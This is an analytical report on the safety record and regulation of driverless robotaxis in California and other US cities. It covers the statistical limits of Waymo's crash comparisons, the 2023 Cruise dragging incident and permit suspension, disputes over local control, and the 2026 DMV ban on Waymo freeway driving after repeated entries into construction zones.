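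| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
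| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix. The difference between those figures comes mostly from the human benchmark, which is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate per mile was slightly lower in Phoenix.

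The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that it had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At a 95 percent reduction, that means about three crashes instead of 58. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is very good even at the low end.

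Late police reports could also change a count this small. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90 percent.

Small changes from one update to the next therefore don't mean much. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction after 170 million miles and 94 percent after 220 million. Its spokesperson gave the second figure to the Los Angeles Times in August 2026, just after California approved Waymo's expansion into 18 counties. The data behind that figure ended in March and included none from San Diego or Sacramento.

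In September, Waymo claimed that its cars had spared at least 841 people from injury. It had calculated that the cars avoided 841 injury crashes, and it assumed that each would have hurt at least one person. It also assumed that people would otherwise have driven the same number of miles. Some riders would have walked or taken a bus, and nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider on board. The figure of 841 is therefore less reliable, but the service isn't harmful overall. At an injury rate 82 percent below the human one, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before total injuries rose.

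### Checks from outside Waymo

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and read the description of each incident to decide whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that 22 percent of 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Random variation in a count of 64 would put the reduction between roughly 59 and 75 percent.

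The researchers found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That is some evidence against the worry that driverless cars avoid hitting things by braking so abruptly that they get hit from behind.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result might reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own work. The study does confirm that Waymo crashes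 less often than people, but the advantage in San Francisco was far smaller than in Waymo's injury data, which cover more severe crashes and a longer period.

Even this check relied on Waymo for the driverless mileage. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because none of them published their mileage. A partial comparison is possible in San Francisco, where companies reported their mileage to state agencies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though Cruise's data covered less than a million miles. A regulator cannot use Waymo's record to approve a competitor.

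*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang used a language model to classify crash descriptions from every company that files with NHTSA. From 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he counted as police-reportable. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46, although that result depends more on the language model's classifications being correct. The method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do, but the pattern fits the intersection and single-vehicle results in Waymo's own study.

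Jang also measured how much empty cars affect the comparison. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes he examined and in 66 percent of the human ones. But about half of driverless crashes involve a robotaxi with nobody on board. Among occupied driverless cars, the share with an injury was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity.

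Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbag results, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, show a similar reduction. Both points are fair. As a rough test, we can use Jang's figures to scale up Waymo's injury rate as if all its cars had been occupied, and remove the correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo would still have about 59 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

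The federal data have other problems that could mislead a regulator. Waymo lists the driver of a driverless car as "None", while Cruise listed a remote driver. When Jang counted only crashes marked "None" as driverless, he got 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Tow records also exaggerate severity, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight.

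The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and often omit facts. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's model identified only seven of these from the text. It also classified 46 percent of crashes with a named police agency as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. Human readers might do better, but they would lack the same facts if they relied on the descriptions alone. Teoh and colleagues called their method of reading the descriptions "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

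Streetsblog raised a different objection in its headline, that human drivers are far too low a bar. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a city might reasonably expect a commercial taxi to do better. Waymo has compared its cars in simulation with a sober driver who is always watching the hazard, but researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because no one knows how many miles people drive in that state. There are also no public data for making the same comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

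The case for using the ordinary average is that it measures what happens when driverless cars replace today's traffic. Waymo also cites modeling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Like Norman's argument about delay, this result applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers.

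### What 50,000 test miles can show

California's minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage is tiny by comparison. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, an average human driver would have 0.165 police-reported crashes over that distance. If crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate, the chance of having none is about 85 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for worse drivers.

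| Crash rate compared with people | Expected crashes in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.165 | 85% |
| 5 times as high | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10 times as high | 1.65 | 19% |
| 20 times as high | 3.3 | 4% |

A car that crashes ten times as often as a human driver would therefore have almost a one-in-five chance of finishing the test without a crash. If a car had no crashes in 50,000 miles, a regulator could be 95 percent confident only that its true rate was below about 60 per million miles, or 18 times the human rate. It would take about 900,000 miles without a crash to show that a car was at least as safe as the average human driver. A car that had any crashes would need to drive farther.

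The threshold can still identify a very unsafe system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving competence and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It would therefore crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles. The tests revealed this without putting the system on a public road, which is a good argument for testing specific skills before counting miles.

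These calculations fit the 50,000 driverless miles best, since a safety driver may prevent some of the crashes in the first 50,000.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Suppose a fleet had driven 220 million miles without a fatal crash. The absence of fatal crashes is hypothetical, as Waymo does not publish a separate figure for them. It considers its mileage too low for a statistically useful comparison.

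If the true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To find the upper limit on *r* with 95 percent confidence, we set this chance to 5 percent, which makes *rn* about 3. The limit is therefore 3 divided by 220 million, or about 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is above the early national estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, so even 220 million miles with no fatal crashes would not rule out a fleet slightly more deadly than average traffic. An average fleet would have about a 9 percent chance of such a record.

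At 271.3 million miles, the limit would be 1.11, almost exactly the national rate. But a single fatal crash would raise it to about 1.75. The fleet would then have to reach a total of about 430 million miles without another fatal crash to bring the limit down to 1.10. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and rural roads.

To learn about deaths, Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into simulations of them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This makes it plausible that Waymo will have fewer fatal crashes than people. But simulations of crashes that people caused cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

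### Why the record may not carry over

The benchmarks exclude freeways, so the 95 percent figure would not apply there even if it were exact. Another reason for caution is that nearly half of Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Waymo had 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Its reduction was only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road and are more dangerous at freeway speeds. It had 88 of these, against an expected 169. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway results once it has driven enough miles there.

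The evidence transfers better to a new city with familiar kinds of streets. In Atlanta, the newest city in the data, Waymo had about seven injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 55 over the same mileage. This supports the company's claim that its technology can move between cities. For serious injuries, human drivers would have had only about two crashes over that mileage, and a fleet no safer than them would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none. The 100 percent reduction that Waymo lists for Atlanta is therefore very weak evidence that its cars prevent serious injuries.

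Austin shows how little a regulator can know at the start. In the IIHS data, which end in 2024, Waymo crashed slightly more often there than human drivers did. By June 2026, Waymo's own data showed 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The two studies count different outcomes, and Waymo may also have improved, but an official who had to decide at the end of 2024 would have had no useful local figure. The data also include almost no driving in snow, so they can't be used to predict how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter. Analysts also noted, according to Quartz (2026), that the results are limited to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, because the cars drive nowhere else.

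Insurers face the same problem when a customer starts doing something new. They often use credibility weighting, which blends the customer's own record with that of a wider group and gives the customer's record more weight as it grows. A regulator assessing a new city could similarly start from Waymo's results on similar streets and rely more on local results as they came in. For freeways, the results from city streets would deserve much less weight.

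New software is harder to judge because Waymo combines all versions in its main figures. The company argues that separating them would leave too few crashes for each version, and that researchers have long pooled data from different versions of safety features such as automatic braking. But pooling can hide large changes. Over its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. Over the next 200 million miles, the rate was about 0.23. The software may have improved, or Waymo may have driven more in easier places.

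An average can hide a decline in the same way. Suppose Waymo released software no safer than human drivers, and the fleet drove 5 million miles with it, which takes about nine days. The fleet would have about 19 injury crashes instead of three or four, but the overall reduction in injury crashes shown on Waymo's safety page would fall only from 82 percent to 81.

Someone tracking the new software's crashes separately could notice the problem quickly. Over 2 million miles, Waymo would normally have one or two injury crashes, while a fleet no safer than human drivers would have seven or eight. A regulator could ask for weekly counts of injury crashes and miles driven for each software version, at least for the first few weeks after a major update. This check would not work for deaths, or for a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

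Waymo answers that it uses its safety framework, not crash data, to decide whether a new release is safe, and that it uses the data afterward to check whether the framework worked. It argues that each good result should increase confidence in the next expansion. That is reasonable within limits, but it makes the quality of the process the main question.

### Harms that the studies do not count

Waymo counts a collision when someone hits one of its stopped cars, but the comparison leaves out problems that don't involve a collision. If a driverless car blocks a fire engine, which then arrives five minutes late, and a person dies in the fire, the death isn't counted. The comparison also leaves out a bus stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, or a car that enters a closed freeway lane and hits nothing.

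Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits a parked van, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA but leaves it out of the comparison. This is fair to both sides, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, but neither rate includes all the harm that a driver causes.

Rates per mile are especially poor at describing failures that affect many cars at once. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so an average over many miles describes them reasonably well. When a power outage stops dozens of driverless cars on the same evening, the effect on ambulances and traffic depends on how many stop together and where. A regulator would need records of when and where each car stopped, how long it stayed there and whom it blocked.

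## Local objections, the 2023 approvals and the suspension of Cruise

San Francisco kept its own log of stalled robotaxis and blocked streets because the state did not make companies report them. The city recorded almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, with a steep rise from March, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). The log depended on residents, transit operators and city workers who happened to see a problem. City officials used it to argue that Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, should expand only as their performance improved. In August 2023 the CPUC instead let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, and less than eleven weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise.

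### What San Francisco asked for

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told a CPUC meeting on August 7, 2023, that her department had 55 written reports of driverless cars getting in its way. Some cars had blocked fire stations, so engines had to come from farther away. Others had driven into emergency scenes, or had hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. Firefighters can usually wave a human driver out of the way, but to move a driverless car they had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car window. Most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls.

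Waymo said at the meeting that when someone had to go and retrieve a car, it took 10 minutes on average, based on 58 cases. Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute. The city's agencies later added that a single 15-minute blockage of a Muni train can upset the timetable for hours and affect tens of thousands of riders.

The city asked the CPUC to limit the cars rather than ban them. It wanted the agency to create measures of readiness for driverless service and publish the results at least 30 days before each expansion. Until then, it wanted Waymo kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and its fleet to grow only in fixed steps. Waymo's request covered more than 95 percent of the city's road miles, and SFMTA objected that granting it would leave all further growth to the company. The city conceded that most of the blockages it had documented did not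 involve Waymo. But without mileage figures, it couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars drove better than Cruise's or had just covered fewer miles.

### Why the CPUC said yes

Both companies could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, day or night, according to CPUC (2023). Cruise could also charge for rides between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on selected streets, under CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). On August 10, 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment, the commissioners voted 3-1 to grant both companies' requests, according to Ionescu's *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (2023).

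The commissioners gave almost the same reasons for approving Waymo, in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), and Cruise, in *Resolution TL-19145*. Each company had submitted everything required by the CPUC's 2020 decision on paid service, including a reasonable passenger safety plan. The 2020 decision did not set performance targets or require a service to grow in a particular order. The DMV, which has authority over whether the cars can drive safely, had approved them for all of San Francisco at all hours. The commissioners therefore refused to reduce the area or hours, or to limit the number of cars. They also noted that they could modify or suspend a permit later.

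The commissioners accepted much of what the city said about its streets. They agreed that cars stopping in unsafe places endanger people and delay transit, and they worried about the more than 400 light-rail crossings in San Francisco that lack active warnings. They also wrote that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa." If that is true, an agency responsible for passengers seems to have little reason to leave the problem of blocked fire engines to others.

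The commissioners answered that the city's "anecdotes" were not a sound enough basis for changing the outcome. The city had only anecdotes because neither the CPUC nor anyone else required the companies to track such incidents. The commissioners invited the city to help design better reporting rules, which they adopted in November 2024, 15 months after the vote. Companies' crash data could also be hard to get. When someone requested Waymo's crash data from the DMV in 2021, the agency invited the company to seek a court order against releasing the full reports, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

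The commissioners had better reason to reject the city's claim that Waymo's cars injured people more often than average drivers did. The city had used six months of data, covering about 1.9 million miles, and had apparently calculated its rate from two crashes. In one, another car hit a Waymo from behind while it waited at a red arrow. In the other, according to Waymo, nothing touched its car. Two crashes in 1.9 million miles are compatible with a true rate from about 0.13 to 3.8 per million miles, so they would have been weak evidence for the city's claim even if both had been Waymo's fault.

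But the shortage of data also weakened the case for approval. The commissioners found that each company had "maintained a good safety record." For Cruise, they cited five collisions without injuries since June 2022, counting only those under its paid driverless permit. That permit covered only selected streets at night, while Cruise was asking to operate across the whole city at all hours. Commissioner John Reynolds said on the day of the vote that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers.

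### From the fire truck to October 2

San Francisco asked the CPUC on August 16 to put the approvals on hold. The following night, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was crossing an intersection with its lights and siren on. An ambulance took the car's passenger away with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

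On August 18, eight days after the CPUC declined to limit fleet size, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until investigators had finished and the company had made its cars safer (Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*). Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The DMV obtained this limit by request, before the 2026 rules gave it explicit power to restrict a fleet.

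At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the DMV concluded that in this case it increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

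### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Some of those employees were about to brief officials. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself," according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. The firm's report is attached to a filing by Cruise (2024). The table combines the report's account with the DMV's.

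| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video on October 3, over a poor connection; a full copy within hours | Not at the first meeting |
| California DMV and highway patrol | Video on October 3 that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop; a full copy by October 13 | Not at the first meeting |
| San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments | The full video on October 3 | Yes, according to Cruise employees |
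| CPUC | Nothing at first; Cruise employees say the agency declined an offer to see the video | No, according to the CPUC |
| News media | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise employees maintained that they had played the full video on October 3, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and that connection problems had probably disrupted playback in three meetings. The law firm found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators.

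That conclusion deserves some caution because the lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview the officials who attended the meetings. They still criticized their own client severely, finding that Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting early news reports, which had blamed its car for the first impact, that they left out the rest of the accident. Fortune (2024) quotes their description of Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its disclosure obligations.

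Even if Cruise's version is right, its approach was bad. Officials would have had to notice 20 feet of movement in a short video split into nine panes, over an unreliable connection, and then ask about it, when someone from Cruise could have told them in one sentence.

### The suspension and its consequences

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED reported that the CPUC also suspended the company's permission to carry passengers.

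The DMV said it suspended the deployment permit because the cars might not respond properly after hitting a pedestrian, which made them unsafe for public use, and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The rule on misrepresentation, as the DMV quoted it, does not mention intent, so the agency did not have to prove that Cruise had lied. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but its cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. In Arizona or Texas today, the state would first have to send a notice and give the company time to correct the problem.

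Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November. A month later, the company said it would lay off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Cruise also recalled its cars after NHTSA opened an investigation. On December 1 the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not be penalized for withholding information and making misleading public statements, and Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024. By then the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to IoT World Today. Cruise eventually withdrew its service from California, according to a draft of the CPUC's 2025 *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*.

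The DMV deserves credit for suspending Cruise quickly, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after receiving the full video. But it could not act on the dragging until it knew about it. A permit that relies on a company's own data works only if the company is candid, and the pressure not to be is greatest after a serious crash. A regulator could rely less on candor by requiring companies to hand over the full recording and vehicle data within a day of any injury.

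### Would the city's limits have prevented it?

The Cruise car could legally have been on Market Street even if the CPUC had rejected the company's request in August. The collision happened half an hour before Cruise's old hours for paid rides would have begun, but even before the vote the company could carry passengers free of charge anywhere in the city at any time. A smaller fleet would have made any collision less likely, and the DMV had already gotten Cruise to reduce its fleet in August.

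The city's log did not predict this failure either. It mostly described cars that got in the way, often by stopping where they shouldn't, whereas on October 2 the car stopped, as it should have, but then moved. The log did suggest that the cars handled unusual scenes badly. A regulator who took it seriously might have asked how a car decides whether it is safe to move after something has gone wrong, though nobody can know whether that question would have exposed the fault.

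The stronger criticism of the August decision is that the commissioners could not distinguish between the two companies. They described both safety records in the same words. Waymo went on to compile the record described in the previous section, while Cruise lost its permits within weeks. Performance standards like those San Francisco wanted might have revealed a difference, but the companies had driven so few miles that the results could easily have been inconclusive.

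The two-agency system also made it easy for a problem to go unaddressed. The CPUC deferred to the DMV on road safety, and the DMV had approved the whole city without requiring companies to count the fire engines and trains they blocked. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, stressed that the agencies' jurisdictions overlap and called on the CPUC to reverse its approvals (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)). Having several agencies did help in one respect, because another agency gave the DMV information that Cruise had not provided.

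### The 2025 court ruling

San Francisco also challenged the Waymo approval in court. At the hearing in November 2024, the city argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). Three justices of the California Court of Appeal ruled against the city on January 14, 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*.

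The court did not decide the matter afresh. It gives the CPUC's findings a strong presumption of correctness and overturns them only if no reasonable person could have reached them, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. The city lost each of its main arguments under that standard:

- The CPUC could concentrate on passengers, because the DMV is responsible for road safety and knows far more about it.
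- It could use an advice letter for a controversial request, because its 2020 decision had provided for one and nobody had challenged that decision.
- It had enough evidence to find that Waymo had a good safety record, since the incidents with driverless Waymos were few and fairly minor.
- Isolated traffic violations did not disqualify Waymo, because the CPUC denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious" ones.

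The justices also rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number" from a limited data set, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

The court found only that the CPUC's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available in 2023. It did not certify Waymo's cars as safe, though that headline might suggest it did. The ruling concerned Waymo's permit, not Cruise's. The justices did not hold that performance limits would have been a bad idea, and they deferred so heavily to the CPUC's choice of policy that they might well have upheld a stricter one.

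Under the ruling, the time for cities to object to the lack of performance standards was 2020, when the CPUC decided not to set any. But San Francisco had no paid driverless service then, and the city had no log of incidents to show the commissioners.

### San Diego's protest in 2026

San Diego's transit agency faced the same obstacle when Waymo asked to expand there. The agency filed a protest about local control, taxis and blocked trolleys, and its taxicab advisory committee filed a separate one. The committee argued that taxis already face more local oversight than ride-hailing companies, and that adding driverless cars without local rules would widen the gap and put drivers out of work.

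Under the CPUC's procedure, an objector may argue, for example, that an advice letter contains a material error or violates an earlier order, but may not object to the policy behind a request that follows existing rules. Waymo pointed out that neither protest disputed that its application was complete or that its safety plan was adequate. CPUC staff agreed that the protests were an attempt to reopen the 2020 decision, and noted that the commissioners had already dismissed similar arguments in 2023. The staff referred the policy questions to the CPUC's current rulemaking on driverless passenger service.

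Staff had little choice, since they can only check a request against the rules the commissioners have adopted. But the referral may have no effect. The draft order for the 2025 rulemaking proposed a long list of questions on subjects such as airports, children riding alone and privately owned driverless cars, but it had no separate headings for local control or interference with transit. San Diego could try to get these added, but Waymo could start paid service there without waiting for the outcome.

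### Local control and the patchwork

The first argument for local control is that cities have to deal with the problems robotaxis cause. When a robotaxi blocks a trolley line, it delays the city's riders, and city staff have to respond. Local officials also know which streets fire engines use and where a stopped car would do the most damage. Residents can vote local officials out of office, but not officials at the DMV.

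Los Angeles's transportation department therefore asked the CPUC in 2023 to let cities use permits to control how many cars operate and where. The CPUC refused to delegate its powers and said that cities could enforce traffic law. San Francisco replied that it lacked the tools to do so. Cruise had described the cities' power as the ability to issue citations for non-moving violations, which would cover a badly parked car but not one that drove into a fire scene. In 2024 the CPUC also overruled objections from Los Angeles and San Mateo County, according to TechSpot.

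The case against city vetoes is mainly practical. A trip from San Francisco to San José passes through a series of small cities, and if each set its own hours and fleet limits, a ride that began legally could break the rules of several cities along the way. Few of those cities could afford engineers to assess a safety case. Waymo has argued that the CPUC rejected municipal vetoes in 2020 to avoid such a patchwork of rules.

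Cities also have interests other than safety. San Diego's transit agency runs buses that may compete with Waymo and regulates taxis, which already compete with it. A council that kept robotaxis out to protect those services could deprive other residents of a service they need. Thirty-eight organizations and officials, including the American Council of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, supported the application Waymo filed in December 2022. Disabled people were divided, however, and some groups complained to the CPUC that Waymo did not have to provide wheelchair-accessible cars.

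These are good reasons not to give every city a veto, but they aren't reasons to reject San Francisco's main request, which was for a state agency to set limits and relax them as performance improved. That would not have created a patchwork. Santa Monica made a similar proposal, with public review and correction of problems before each new phase. The state has since gone some way toward this by collecting data on stoppages and giving the DMV power to restrict part of a service. It could also require the DMV to investigate when a city documents repeated interference with transit or emergency crews, and to publish its reasons if it takes no action. Under that rule, the company would still answer to a single regulator, and San Diego's objection would have received a decision on its merits.

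## Failures found after expansion, and California's 2026 freeway ban

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed parts of freeways at least 24 times. No public account links any of these entries to a collision or an injury. The California DMV still barred the cars from freeways on November 11, but let them keep carrying passengers on every other kind of road. The order was much narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise. It came almost five months after Waymo recalled its cars for the same problem.

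### From employee trips to the June recall

Waymo brought passengers onto freeways in stages. Employees, journalists and other guests rode there for more than a year before paying customers could, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. In November 2025 it opened freeways to customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Riders had to choose a freeway setting in the app, and the car took the freeway only if that made the trip substantially faster. Some Bay Area rides were up to 50 percent shorter as a result.

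The first construction-zone entries that Waymo later reported to regulators happened in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such cases followed on April 19, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operations tracked and responded to closures.

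That remedy suited closures that someone could look up beforehand. It did not prevent seven cars in the Bay Area from driving between cones into lanes where construction was under way on May 18. Waymo said this happened because the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home from San Mateo to San Francisco in a Waymo that month when it entered a construction zone. He said there were signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighborhood. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

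The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Within days, a Waymo spokesperson said the company was updating its software and expected to resume the routes soon, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver.

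Waymo's first recall filing with NHTSA, on June 17, described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating protocols. In the amended filing of July 2, Waymo said the new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo had also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29.

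The form has a separate field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank both times. Waymo also did not say how many construction zones the new software had handled correctly, on the road or in simulation, before the cars returned. Outsiders can see what Waymo changed but not why it believed the change was enough.

### The return to freeways and eleven more entries

Waymo resumed freeway rides for customers on July 29, starting in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Sixteen days later, when Waymo's freeway software was about two months old, CPUC staff approved the company's expansion into 18 counties.

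Rivers reports that Waymo's November recall filing, numbered 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three happened after Waymo had tried on its own to reduce this risk by adjusting where its cars could operate on November 6, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. The press accounts do not specify which roads the adjustment removed. Either the cars entered closures in places that Waymo still considered safe, or the adjustment did not work as intended.

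| Entries | What the cars did | Response | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp-closure signs | Temporary freeway limits; better tracking of closures | 29 days later |
| Seven in the Bay Area, May 18 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Freeway limits for 37 days; recall; new software | From October 1 |
| Eight, October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its own operating area | Three days later |
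| Three, November 9 | Entered closed lanes | State ban; national pause; second recall | None by the end of November |

A different kind of failure occurred on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on November 6, while California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo sped past the stopped cars and tried to get around the patrol vehicles, and several officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A video of the incident drew more than 3.3 million views.

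The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo's filing describes that improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The obstacle on I-280 was a line of police cars on an open freeway, so the improvement may not have applied.

### What the DMV found and ordered

The DMV's restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test with a safety driver. The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect.

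In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV said that Waymo's vehicles "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones, where there are workers, vehicles and equipment. It cited the I-280 incident and three cars that had entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. It added that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective actions. The DMV therefore based its finding on the repetition as well as the danger of each entry.

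The date of the Burlingame entries is unclear. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts them on November 5, the day before the I-280 incident, which would place them among the eight earlier incidents. But according to Freedom Bunker, the DMV called them the latest in the series, which would better fit the three entries of November 9. If they happened on November 9, the DMV acted within two days.

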